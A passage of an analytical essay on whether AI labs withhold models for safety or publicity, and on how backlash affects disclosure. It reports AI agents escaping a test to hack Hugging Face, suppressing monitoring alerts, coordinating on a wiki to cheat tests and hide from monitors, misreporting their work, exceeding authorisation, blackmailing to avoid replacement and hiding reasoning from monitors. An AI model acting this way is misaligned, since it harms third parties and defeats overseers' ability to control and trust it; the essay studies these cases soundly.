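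If Epoch AI is right, Anthropic did not invent the danger, though it may have overstated part of it. A seven-month lead is also short. On the same trend, other labs would have reached this level around November whatever Anthropic did. That is a good reason to give defenders a few months' head start, but not to withhold a model permanently.

A more serious objection is that Anthropic could not have sold Mythos widely in April anyway. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic hid Mythos 5 limits on ML research*, an item on a news aggregator, sets out the theory that the model is huge and expensive to run, that Anthropic may not have had the computing power to serve everyone, and that large new computing deals could later have made a general release possible. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Claude Mythos 3 capabilities and additions*, gives technical grounds for this theory. Mythos cost users five times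 as much as the earlier Opus 4, which might reflect the expense of running so large a model on hardware that doesn't quite suit it. According to the post, Anthropic and its cloud partners probably would not have enough of the better hardware until late 2026.

If the theory is right, the decision cost Anthropic little revenue, because it didn't have the capacity to serve more customers. But a company that is only short of chips would normally raise its price or keep a waiting list, and sell to whoever pays most. Anthropic did charge a high price, but it also chose users by whether they had important software to protect, which makes sense only if it was thinking about attacks. It gave up little revenue by choosing this way, since large technology companies are good customers too. Probably both the shortage and the danger influenced Anthropic, and the shortage made it easier to act on the danger.

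A lab can have a commercial motive to withhold a model even without a shortage. If the lab is a few months ahead, its customers have nowhere better to go, so it loses few of them by waiting. Meanwhile, people hear that its model is the strongest.

### Fable 5 and the June order

On 9 June, two months after the warning, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use. It ran on the same model as Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Safeguards sent certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch, so some legitimate scientific and security work would also go to the weaker model.

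Anthropic said that defenders needed time to prepare for the model's hacking ability, and they had two months before the release. Anthropic had also added a filter meant to restrict that ability, though it was still unclear whether the filter worked. The quick release therefore does not prove, as cynics claimed, that the danger was never serious.

On 12 June the US government issued an export control order barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone to comply. In a statement quoted in Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, the company complained that officials had given no details. It believed they had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards. Amazon appears to have reported the jailbreak, even though it is an investor in Anthropic. After reviewing a demonstration,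 Anthropic said the technique had found a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. Customers got both models back on 1 July.

Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, asks why Anthropic would release Fable at all if Mythos is so dangerous, and why it would fight a government that is doing what Anthropic claims to want. Anthropic's two positions could both be true in principle, because a model can be dangerous without its safeguards while one narrow way around them exposes very little of that danger. But Anthropic stressed the danger when it controlled access, and stressed how small the problem was when officials took control. An outsider should discount both claims because each suited the company when it was made.

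The order also complicates the first premise. Talk of danger brought Anthropic attention, but it may also have helped persuade officials to take the company's best products off the market for almost three weeks. A lab that treats such warnings as free advertising overlooks the risk that they will lead to restrictions.

A restriction unrelated to hacking gives critics better evidence of a pretext. In the system card for Fable 5, Anthropic disclosed that it would limit the model's usefulness to people building frontier language models, for example when they asked for help with training systems or chip design. It would not notify users. Anthropic would alter the request, adjust the model's internal activity or retrain a small part of the model, so that it still answered but did the work less well. The company expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1 percent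 of organisations. Its stated reason was that Fable could speed up other developers who build equally risky models with weaker safeguards. Those developers are also Anthropic's competitors, and its terms of service already prohibited them from using Claude to build competing models.

The policy analyst Dean Ball called the hidden limits "shockingly hostile", according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic quickly changed the policy. It still restricts requests of this kind, but it now tells users when it refuses one or answers with a weaker model. Hiding the limits had some safety purpose, since people find it harder to evade a limit they can't see, but it also left honest users with poor work and no explanation. The restriction itself serves safety and competition equally well. Anthropic would have a sound commercial reason to keep it even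 if the danger disappeared, and outsiders can't tell which reason came first.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI gave a much less flattering reason for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had cancelled the model's October release, and OpenAI confirmed it. According to *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model fell short in staying within what users had authorised and in how it reported its work to them. At times it gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations* (Reece, 2026), a blog post that quotes the Journal's article, adds that the model would continue without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe. It was also less lazy than its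 predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and the same persistence may explain both this improvement and its failure to ask permission.

The timing invites suspicion. Over the summer, OpenAI's test agents had gained access to an Australian government Medicare portal and broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just joined other industry leaders in calling for slower AI development. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington the next day. OpenAI's developer conference was the same day as that meeting, and Reece presumes that the company coordinated the Journal's story to lower expectations for the conference. That is plausible, since Jain gave the newspaper an interview. But a company can plan the publicity for a decision it made for other reasons, and OpenAI had to say something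 before developers arrived expecting a new model.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, expected people to call the decision a publicity stunt and replied by pointing to the harm it did OpenAI. Users were promising to switch to Anthropic's models, and OpenAI had to face its developers without the product. Investors were reacting badly to talk about safety, the opposite of what one would expect if warnings made a lab more valuable. The two leading labs also disagreed about what to tell the public. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its work over safety concerns in August, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own precautions were solid enough for it to carry on. Both were preparing to sell shares. If warnings reliably raised a lab's value, Anthropic would have had good reason to join in, but it chose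 to advertise its precautions instead.

A warning that a model hacks too well also advertises it to anyone who wants a capable model. Hearing that a model misreports its own work gives customers no such reason to want it. This makes the publicity explanation less likely for GPT-6.1, but the model may simply have been a poor product. Customers dislike software that exceeds its instructions and then misreports the result. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to shelve the model even if it endangered nobody, and citing a failed safety test sounds more responsible than saying that customers would dislike the product.

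OpenAI's treatment of the previous version makes its release standard unclear. It paused parts of the work on Astra that summer because of the model's hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes this as perhaps the first public example of a frontier lab slowing a model for that reason. On 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite its Critical rating in cybersecurity, with stronger protections against harmful use, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes.

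On the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, Britain's AI Security Institute published test results for GPT-6 Astra, which Jackson quotes. In simulations, the model carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. It invented identities to deceive developers, argued against accurate security reviews from fake accounts, and delivered malicious code to open-source projects. It often seemed to know it was in a simulation, though it also attacked targets it described as real. So OpenAI was selling a model that overstepped its instructions while refusing to sell the next one for a similar fault. Either GPT-6.1 was clearly worse or OpenAI had raised its standard after the summer, and it isn't clear from Jain's remarks which is true.

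The delay was short. OpenAI said it would keep the same base model and work on the faults in later versions, and by November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra. The company gave up some weeks of sales of a better model, while GPT-6 Astra stayed on the market. That was more than it gave up over GPT-2, but far less than it would have lost by giving up a product entirely.

Several of those who approved of the decision disliked how OpenAI had reached it. Senator Chris Van Hollen welcomed it but objected that, without mandatory testing standards, "we're just trusting the AI giants". His post is reproduced in *OpenAI Scraps Rollout of New Model over Safety Concerns* (lamplighter, 2026), on a discussion site. Jackson also gives OpenAI credit but considers it negligent to let any private company make the decision alone. Neither objection depends on whether OpenAI was sincere.

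### What employees say about unreleased models

Employees have less to gain from a company's publicity than its executives do, and many of them share the fear. The people who spoke to Mills for the November 2026 report on Anthropic and OpenAI described unreleased models as difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Labs train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and the more capable models had become better at cheating, sometimes by getting around safety measures. The most advanced ones hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people who monitor them. Some employees thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

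The testimony is anonymous, so the speakers risked little by giving it. AI companies commonly pay staff partly in shares, and Anthropic's had begun trading only days before the report appeared, so employees who held shares could benefit from a story about astonishing secret models. But much of what these people told Mills was unwelcome to their employers. They feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Publicity is a poor explanation for why someone would argue for an end to training, since that would threaten the value of their own shares.

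OpenAI replied to Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson added that the company might hold back even when it was costly, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Jain had made a similar commitment for OpenAI in September, promising that development would be safe inside the company as well as in products.

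These replies point to a weakness in the phrase "too dangerous to release". The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running on models that OpenAI had not released. Restricting access reduces the danger that criminals will use a model, but if nobody can control the model, the company's own staff create a danger every time they run it. A lab that withholds such a model from customers while using it freely for research has protected the public less than its announcement suggests.

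### Sincere belief that suits the business

Thompson, in Stratechery, thinks that Anthropic both believes its warnings and profits from them, whereas much of the argument about publicity assumes that a company does only one or the other. In his view, Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe that they alone take the danger of superintelligence seriously enough, and this belief keeps leading them to policies that also help the business. He calls this "the most beautiful coincidence in the world" and compares the company to Apple, which has always presented its self-interested decisions as good for users and has often been right.

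One of Thompson's examples is Anthropic's decision, with Fable 5, to keep all usage data for 30 days, even for business customers it had promised to keep none for. Anthropic said that it needed the data to prevent jailbreaks and would not train on it. Thompson points out that records of real use are among the most valuable things a lab can have for improving its models, and that Anthropic did nothing to bind itself to not training on them, such as storing the data with a third party. Thompson also expects the company to restrict outside developers' access in the name of safety while selling more finished tools directly to users, in competition with those developers.

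The sincerity also has commercial value. Researchers want to build powerful AI and to feel that they are the responsible people to build it, and Anthropic offers both. OpenAI spent years divided over whether it was a research lab or a consumer company, and Thompson thinks it lost many talented people to Anthropic as a result.

This explains more than the pretext argument does. It accounts for why Anthropic's staff keep defending decisions that look cynical from outside, and it doesn't require many people to keep a secret. Its weakness is that a critic can apply it to any safety measure that happens to make money. One could test it by looking for measures that make sense given Anthropic's beliefs but not its finances. A candidate is the company's dispute with the US Department of War, which wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic held out for tighter controls on surveillance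 and autonomous weapons, at the risk of losing a very large customer. Thompson reads the dispute as proof that Anthropic wants the final say over how anyone uses its models, and both readings could be correct.

The claim that safety reasons are a mere pretext has little support. We have no evidence in any of the three cases that a lab invented a danger it did not see, and outside reviewers found that a good part of the danger from Mythos was real. It is more defensible to say that labs' interests influence which dangers they believe in and emphasise. Leaders will accept a warning more readily when caution requires little sacrifice, as it did for OpenAI in 2019 and may have for Anthropic in April 2026. They will also talk more willingly about a danger that makes the model look powerful than about one that makes it look defective. GPT-6.1 is a partial exception, but it followed a summer in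 which the defects had already become public.

### Telling a costly decision from a cheap one

The tests of motive in the previous section apply here, but a claim of danger also provides evidence of its own. The table compares what one would expect from a lab that mainly fears harm and from one that mainly wants attention.

| Evidence | Lab that fears harm | Lab that wants attention | What outsiders know |
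|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Withholds the model even with servers to spare | Withholds what it could not have served anyway | Anthropic may have been short of hardware in April 2026 |
| Internal use | Restricts its own staff and agents too | Goes on using the model freely | OpenAI suspended tool-use training for its most capable models |
| Outside testing | Lets independent testers check the claim | Describes results that nobody can check | The AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview |
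| Standards | Fixes the limit before it tests | Explains the limit afterwards | GPT-6 Astra reached OpenAI's Critical level, and OpenAI released it with extra protections |
| A warning that hurts the company | Stands by it | Plays it down | Anthropic called the flaws found through the June jailbreak minor |

Evidence about computing power would help most in settling this question, but outsiders almost never get it. If Anthropic had shown an auditor its spare capacity and its waiting customers in April, the auditor could have estimated the sales lost by withholding the model. Anthropic could have used a large estimate to answer most of the cynics. If the estimate had been near zero, the decision would not have been evidence either way about the danger.

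Restricting internal use is the next best sign, because it slows a lab's research and lets competitors pull ahead. OpenAI's suspension of tool-use training, which Stanciuc reports, is a sacrifice of this kind. But it came after agents had already attacked other organisations, so fear of lawsuits and regulators may explain it as well as fear of harm.

What a lab loses by withholding a model has to be weighed against what it gains. A company that is about to sell shares or meet the president may willingly lose a few weeks of sales to look trustworthy, in which case the lost sales are like spending on advertising. A longer delay is harder to explain as publicity, because the good press arrives in the first few days while the lost sales keep growing.

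Even when a lab gives up a lot by withholding a model, its decision shows only that it believed the model was dangerous. OpenAI seems to have believed its warning about GPT-2, and later concluded that part of it was premature. To learn whether a model is dangerous, outsiders need people who don't work for the lab to test it while it is still restricted.

Decisions a lab makes without announcing them would be better evidence of sincerity than any announcement, since a lab can't be seeking attention for something it keeps quiet. Outsiders rarely hear of such decisions. The delayed training run that Anthropic mentioned to Mills comes fairly close, because a delay slows the lab's work and isn't very newsworthy, but even that became public when the company was answering a reporter's questions.

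## Public backlash and the cost of disclosing bad news

Bad publicity about a faulty model or an accident affects later release decisions in two ways. The first concerns products.

1. A company releases a system that fails in public.
2. Journalists, customers and investors blame the company.
3. The company and its rivals conclude that failure costs more than they had thought.
4. They delay or restrict later systems, including some that would have hurt nobody.

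The second concerns information.

1. A company finds a fault in its own system and reports it.
2. The report gives critics, lawyers and regulators material they would not otherwise have had.
3. Companies that have the same fault, but didn't look for it or didn't mention it, suffer nothing.
4. All of them learn that it is safer to say less.

The disclosure penalty is the bad press, lawsuits or regulation that people face for reporting a fault and avoid by staying silent. People who fear this penalty hide the fault and leave it unfixed, whereas a company that fears its product will fail may test it more carefully, which can protect the public.

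### Tay, Galactica and Google's late chatbot

Microsoft put Tay, a chatbot meant to sound like a young American, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Users found they could make it repeat whatever they typed, and some of them organised to send it abuse. Tay was soon praising Hitler and insulting people by name, and Microsoft took it down after about 16 hours. Peter Lee, who ran the company's research division, apologised for not having foreseen the attack. Microsoft already had a similar bot in China, XiaoIce, which had some 40 million users and had caused no comparable trouble.

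Microsoft's chatbot Tay hurt the people it insulted, though only slightly by the standards of Twitter, where such abuse was common. The rest of the damage was mostly embarrassment. The abuse made the news because a large company's product had written it. Microsoft's next English-language bot, Zo, avoided politics and religion. Quartz reported in 2018 that Zo changed the subject even when a user mentioned being bullied for being Muslim, so Microsoft's caution had made the bot worse for people who meant no harm. The Washington Post reported in January 2023 that big technology companies had been nervous about public chatbots since Tay.

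In November 2022 Meta released Galactica, a language model trained on 48 million scientific papers, textbooks and other reference works. Scientists who tried the public demo quickly got it to produce fluent nonsense, including an article on the history of bears in space and papers credited to real researchers who had not written them. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, called Galactica dangerous because its mistakes sounded authoritative. Meta withdrew the demo after three days.

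Nobody has shown that Galactica hurt anyone in that time, though Black's worry was reasonable. Meta left the model's weights available for researchers to download, so anyone who wanted to produce fake papers in bulk still could. Withdrawing the demo protected casual users who might have believed a false answer and spared Meta further ridicule, but did little to prevent deliberate misuse.

Two weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which also invented facts and citations, but the public loved it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in January 2023 that Google and Meta had a lot to lose by putting out systems that make things up. OpenAI, a much smaller company, had less to lose.

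Google had announced a comparable system, LaMDA, in 2021 but opened it only to limited groups of testers. At a staff meeting in December 2022, employees asked whether the company had missed its chance. According to CNBC, the head of AI research, Jeff Dean, said Google had to move more conservatively than a small start-up because of the "reputational risk". He also said accuracy was very important in anything people would use like a search engine. The concern about accuracy is partly about harm, since someone who trusts a wrong answer about a medicine could be injured, but the concern about reputation would apply even if wrong answers hurt nobody.

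Eight weeks later, on 6 February 2023, Google announced Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA. In an advertisement, one of Bard's answers incorrectly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken in 2004. Reuters pointed out the error on 8 February. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by nearly 8 percent that day, losing about $100 billion in market value. The error may not have caused most of the fall, because Microsoft had just presented a chatbot for its Bing search engine and Google's own event that day disappointed investors.

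Google had now suffered roughly what Dean had feared, yet six weeks later it opened Bard to the public in the United States and Britain. Its models still invented facts. Bloomberg later reported that an employee testing Bard had received scuba diving advice that could have led to serious injury or death. The main change since December was that ChatGPT threatened Google's search business, which made waiting more expensive. Google may also have seen how readily people forgave ChatGPT's errors and expected less damage from its own. Under either explanation, Google's earlier caution depended more on competition and public reaction than on how many people a false answer might hurt.

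Microsoft's behaviour changed in the same way. When no competitor was winning customers with a chatbot, it withdrew Tay within a day. In February 2023 its Bing chatbot told a New York Times reporter that it loved him and that he should leave his wife, but Microsoft kept the product online and limited the length of conversations.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

A backlash can also stop university researchers from publishing, even though they have no product to protect. Over about four months from November 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a mark called a delta to any comment that changes their view, so the researchers could use deltas to measure persuasion. They did not disclose that the comments were written by AI.

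The researchers compared three methods. In the first, the model saw only the post it was answering. In the second, another model guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts, and the first model used those guesses to tailor its argument. The third used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that about 17 percent of comments earned deltas with the first method, 18 percent with the second and 9 percent with the third, compared with about 3 percent for human commenters. Tailoring therefore added almost nothing. The large gap between machines and humans is harder to interpret, because the researchers did not randomly assign human commenters to posts, and a delta shows only that posters said they had changed their minds.

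The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment after finishing it, and the moderators told the members in April 2025. Accounts in the study had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement. The researchers' instructions had falsely told the models that the users had given informed consent. Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment deeply wrong, morally and legally, and announced formal legal demands. According to the moderators, the university at first answered their complaint by arguing that the risks were minimal and that suppressing publication would be out of proportion to the value of the findings. Within days of the public outcry, the university said the researchers had decided not to publish.

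The researchers deceived people who had not agreed to take part, some of whom were discussing painful subjects, and broke the forum's rule that users must disclose AI-written comments. These are strong ethical reasons not to run the experiment, but weaker reasons not to publish the results, because the deception had already happened and a paper without names would not deceive anyone again. The moderators' best argument against publication was that it would reward the method and encourage others to copy it.

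The reputational objection was that the paper would keep the scandal alive and attach the university's name to it. The university already knew the main facts about consent and deception when it defended publication. It then faced public anger and a legal threat, which probably led to the decision not to publish, although the criticism may also have persuaded the researchers that they had been wrong. The result spread anyway because journalists had the draft, and people now cite a figure on machine persuasion that no journal has reviewed.

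### When silence is cheaper than reporting

A little arithmetic shows when the disclosure penalty should keep a company quiet. Let P be what a company loses once people know about a fault, C the extra loss if they also learn that it hid the fault, and q the chance that they find out without its help. Reporting costs P. Silence costs q × (P + C) on average. A company that cares only about these losses will report when

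q > P / (P + C).

Suppose that bad news does a company 10 units of harm when it becomes public (P), and that being caught concealing it adds another 10 (C). The company then reports only if it thinks the chance of exposure is above one half. If C is 30 instead, a chance above one quarter is enough. The threshold also falls to one quarter if C stays at 10 but an honest report earns the company goodwill worth 5, which reduces the net harm of reporting to 5.

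Nobody can measure these quantities well, and people in companies also act from conscience. But P includes fair punishment, which is easy to overlook. A court raises P when it fines a company for careless testing without considering how the carelessness came to light. If C stays the same, the next company has less reason to report but more reason to test carefully, so the fine may still do more good than harm.

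### Blackmail in a test

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) was the company's first to assess in detail whether a model might pursue aims its developers did not intend. In one test, Claude worked as an assistant at a fictional company and read emails revealing that another model would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Anthropic designed the test to leave Claude little choice but to accept the replacement or threaten the engineer. Claude attempted blackmail in 84 percent of runs, even when the emails said the new model shared its values.

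News organisations around the world reported that Anthropic's new model resorted to blackmail when people tried to replace it. This was an accurate account of a test involving a fictional engineer, but a reader who saw only the headline could easily have thought that it had happened in a real office. Details also became less accurate as the story spread. The Jerusalem Post wrote of blackmail and similar misconduct in as many as 96 percent of scenarios tested before the model's release, but that figure comes from a follow-up study in June 2025 and is the share of repeated runs of a single scenario.

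In that study, Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers. Many besides Claude resorted to blackmail, and a Google model did so as often as Claude. Yet the story remained associated with Claude, whose developer had run and published the test. It was still in the news a year later. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports Anthropic's explanation that the model picked up the behaviour from internet text about evil machines, and its claim to have removed the fault from newer models.

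This was almost entirely a penalty for disclosure, because there was no accident or victim and no law had been broken. But the penalty seems to have been mild. There is no sign that Anthropic lost many customers over it, and some readers probably admired the company for publishing the test or were impressed by a model that could scheme.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to break into Hugging Face's servers. The agents ran on OpenAI models, and they had escaped onto the internet from an environment where OpenAI was testing how well those models could hack. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that there were about 700 agents and that the intrusion lasted two and a half days. The agents got into five customer datasets. Hugging Face concluded that they were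 looking for the answers to the test. In its technical report, OpenAI attributed the intrusion mainly to a research model that it used only in-house.

OpenAI had little choice about disclosing the attack. The San Francisco broadcaster KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. By the time OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July, Hugging Face had already announced that it suspected an AI agent, according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. Hugging Face was investigating and the FBI had been alerted, so the agents would probably have been traced to OpenAI anyway.

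The legal consequences came quickly. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and a coalition of other states' attorneys general demanded answers from OpenAI in a letter of 4 August. Alabama followed with a subpoena on 24 August, announced in the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Two days later OpenAI published its technical report, which made the company look worse. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 27 June a monitoring tool had raised an alarm about agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. Staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the test. A month earlier, another team had seen agents using the board and reaching the internet without permission.

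California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state wants court orders, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations and $2,500 for each proven breach of its unfair competition law. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and stonewalling investigators. According to the complaint, OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 losses of control in testing, then admitted to investigators that there had been more than 80.

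OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state appeared to be singling the company out over a problem every major lab had identified, and pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) also notes that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, used some of OpenAI's later disclosures against it. These included an October report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring, and a research paper finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. California would probably have sued without these disclosures, but OpenAI's lawyers may well be more wary of the next such paper.

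European officials are moving more slowly. In October they requested information from both OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. The AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces the EU's AI Act, considered the documents insufficient that the companies had volunteered, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies. Fines can reach 3 percent of yearly sales, but the Act exempts research. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that legal experts doubt the Act covers accidents during tests.

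The break-in also made OpenAI more cautious about its products. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that in August the company said it would develop models more slowly while it overhauled its research and training systems. In September it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Unlike Microsoft after Tay, OpenAI was responding to an attack on another company's computers, so the harm alone justified much of its caution.

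### Anthropic's reports on itself

Nine days after OpenAI took responsibility, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its own models. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic found the cases in a review of its past cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's scandal may have prompted that review, in which case one lab's public failure led another to disclose more.

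On 9 October Anthropic reported more unintended actions by its models on real websites, some run by federal, state and local government agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes how the models exploited basic software flaws to run commands, submitted forms they should have left alone and bypassed restrictions on public data. Anthropic considered these cases less severe than the earlier ones. It had briefed the White House and notified each agency. It withheld names because some of those affected had asked it to. The White House then directed AI companies to secure their systems.

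The headline of Moon (2026), *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, is harsher than Anthropic would have chosen, but not unfair. Most people would call it an attempted break-in if a stranger used a software flaw to run commands on their website.

In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The model wrote that it remembered someone in the area who matched the description, and it left the name and contact fields blank. The tip arrived on 18 July, and Anthropic took more than two months to discover it (Mitchell 2026, *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*). Anthropic notified the police on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*). The police had marked the tip as spam, and it apparently diverted no officers. They called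 the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" (Fortune, October, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*).

The police criticism was reasonable. A false lead in a murder case can waste detectives' time or put an innocent person under suspicion, and a company that gives software access to the internet should notice within days what it has sent. But most of the delay came before Anthropic found the tip. If it found the tip more than two months after 18 July, it told the police within about three weeks. Without Anthropic's report, the police would have had an anonymous message in a spam folder and no reason to connect it with any company. The chance of exposure was close to zero, so a lab that considered only its own losses would have kept quiet.

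### An extinction warning

Staff can also suffer for giving an unwelcome opinion. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned with a post on X accusing the leading labs of "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him, putting the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent and saying that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

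Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that people widely treated Hubinger's post as either a terrible communications blunder or calculated fear marketing before Anthropic's sale of shares. Neither reaction addresses whether he was right. The marketing theory is also implausible, because a company trying to attract investors would be unlikely to advertise that it has no plan for controlling its future products. Hubinger's estimate was not unusual. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had put the risk at 10 to 20 percent, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had spoken of a 25 percent chance of things going very badly.

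Some people took the warning seriously, including Senator Bernie Sanders, who arranged a briefing for colleagues. The sale of shares in November was the largest on record, so the warning can't have frightened investors much. It may have mainly hurt other employees, who saw that a candid answer could become a public relations problem for their employer. No one has shown that they became quieter as a result.

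### Punishing the fault or the report

One could fairly reply that the public has a right to be angry about a break-in, and that companies shouldn't escape blame by disclosing it. The table sorts reactions by what people objected to and whether the company could have avoided the reaction by keeping quiet.

| Reaction | Main objection | Avoidable by silence? |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail headlines | A test result | Yes |
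| State investigations of OpenAI | The Hugging Face break-in | Probably not, since the victim had found it |
| California's suit | Careless testing, misleading assurances and withheld information | Probably not |
| Planned EU investigation of Anthropic | Break-ins at three organisations | Perhaps, since Anthropic found them itself |
| Philadelphia police complaint | Slow detection and reporting | Almost certainly |
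| Reaction to Hubinger | A frank opinion | Yes |

The heaviest penalties so far have been for conduct or concealment rather than disclosure. In its complaint, California faults OpenAI for saying too little, which makes silence riskier and should encourage reporting. The penalties that most clearly resulted from disclosure itself have been bad publicity, which large companies can survive. The planned European investigation of Anthropic is the most troubling case for anyone who wants labs to search their own records, because it would punish real misconduct that officials might never have heard of if Anthropic hadn't looked. Officials could reduce the problem by treating a prompt, full report as a reason for leniency.

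Openness can also earn trust, though the evidence for this is thin. In September Anthropic published a transcript in which Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking after researchers had edited the record to make it clearer that the target might be real. Anthropic also gave METR wide access for an independent investigation. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new filter that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test and alerts a human. Outsiders who can read about both the fault and the fix have better grounds for confidence than those who get only assurances. California's suit names only OpenAI, but that doesn't show that openness protected Anthropic, because the attack by hundreds of OpenAI's agents was also much worse.

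### Do labs report less after being punished?

The best evidence that AI companies withhold bad news comes from OpenAI's handling of an incident on DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming wiki. For about two months from mid-May 2026, OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to the site, using it to exchange tips on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors. When moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent pointed the others to a backup page. Independent researchers published the story in September, and OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters had reported it.

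OpenAI had known about the matter for weeks, and Reuters' sources said that officials kept it "under wraps" while executives dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face (quoted on programmer Simon Willison's blog). *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that unnamed employees said executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but the accusation was about executives. After the break-in, two members of Congress had also asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them said the company had refused to answer.

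Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports OpenAI's explanation that the incident resembled ones it had already shared. OpenAI added that the industry had no standard for reporting such incidents. The explanation has some merit, since a company can't publish every misbehaviour of every test agent. But a second swarm of agents coordinating on someone else's website, weeks before the Hugging Face attack, was exactly what investigators and legislators wanted to know about. The timing fits the disclosure penalty well, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI would have reported the wiki incident if there had been less public backlash.

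The exposure then had the opposite effect, leading OpenAI to promise a framework for reporting incidents. The company disclosed six more cases under it later that month. In terms of the formula, OpenAI had learned that outsiders could find such incidents without its help and that concealing them also hurt the company.

Anthropic's record suggests that bad press does not always stop a lab from publishing unflattering results. Six months after the blackmail headlines, it published a study of an experimental model that had learned to cheat in training and went on to sabotage safety tools. IBTimes UK covered it under the headline *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, which continued with the claim that the AI had hidden "dangerous intent" 70 percent of the time. In 2026 Anthropic published further case studies of models that altered records, hid code changes and coached a human colleague.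 But Anthropic sells itself partly on candour about risk, which makes it the lab least likely to be put off, and it could also report that it had largely fixed the original blackmail problem. A company without that reputation may have seen the headlines and decided not to run such tests.

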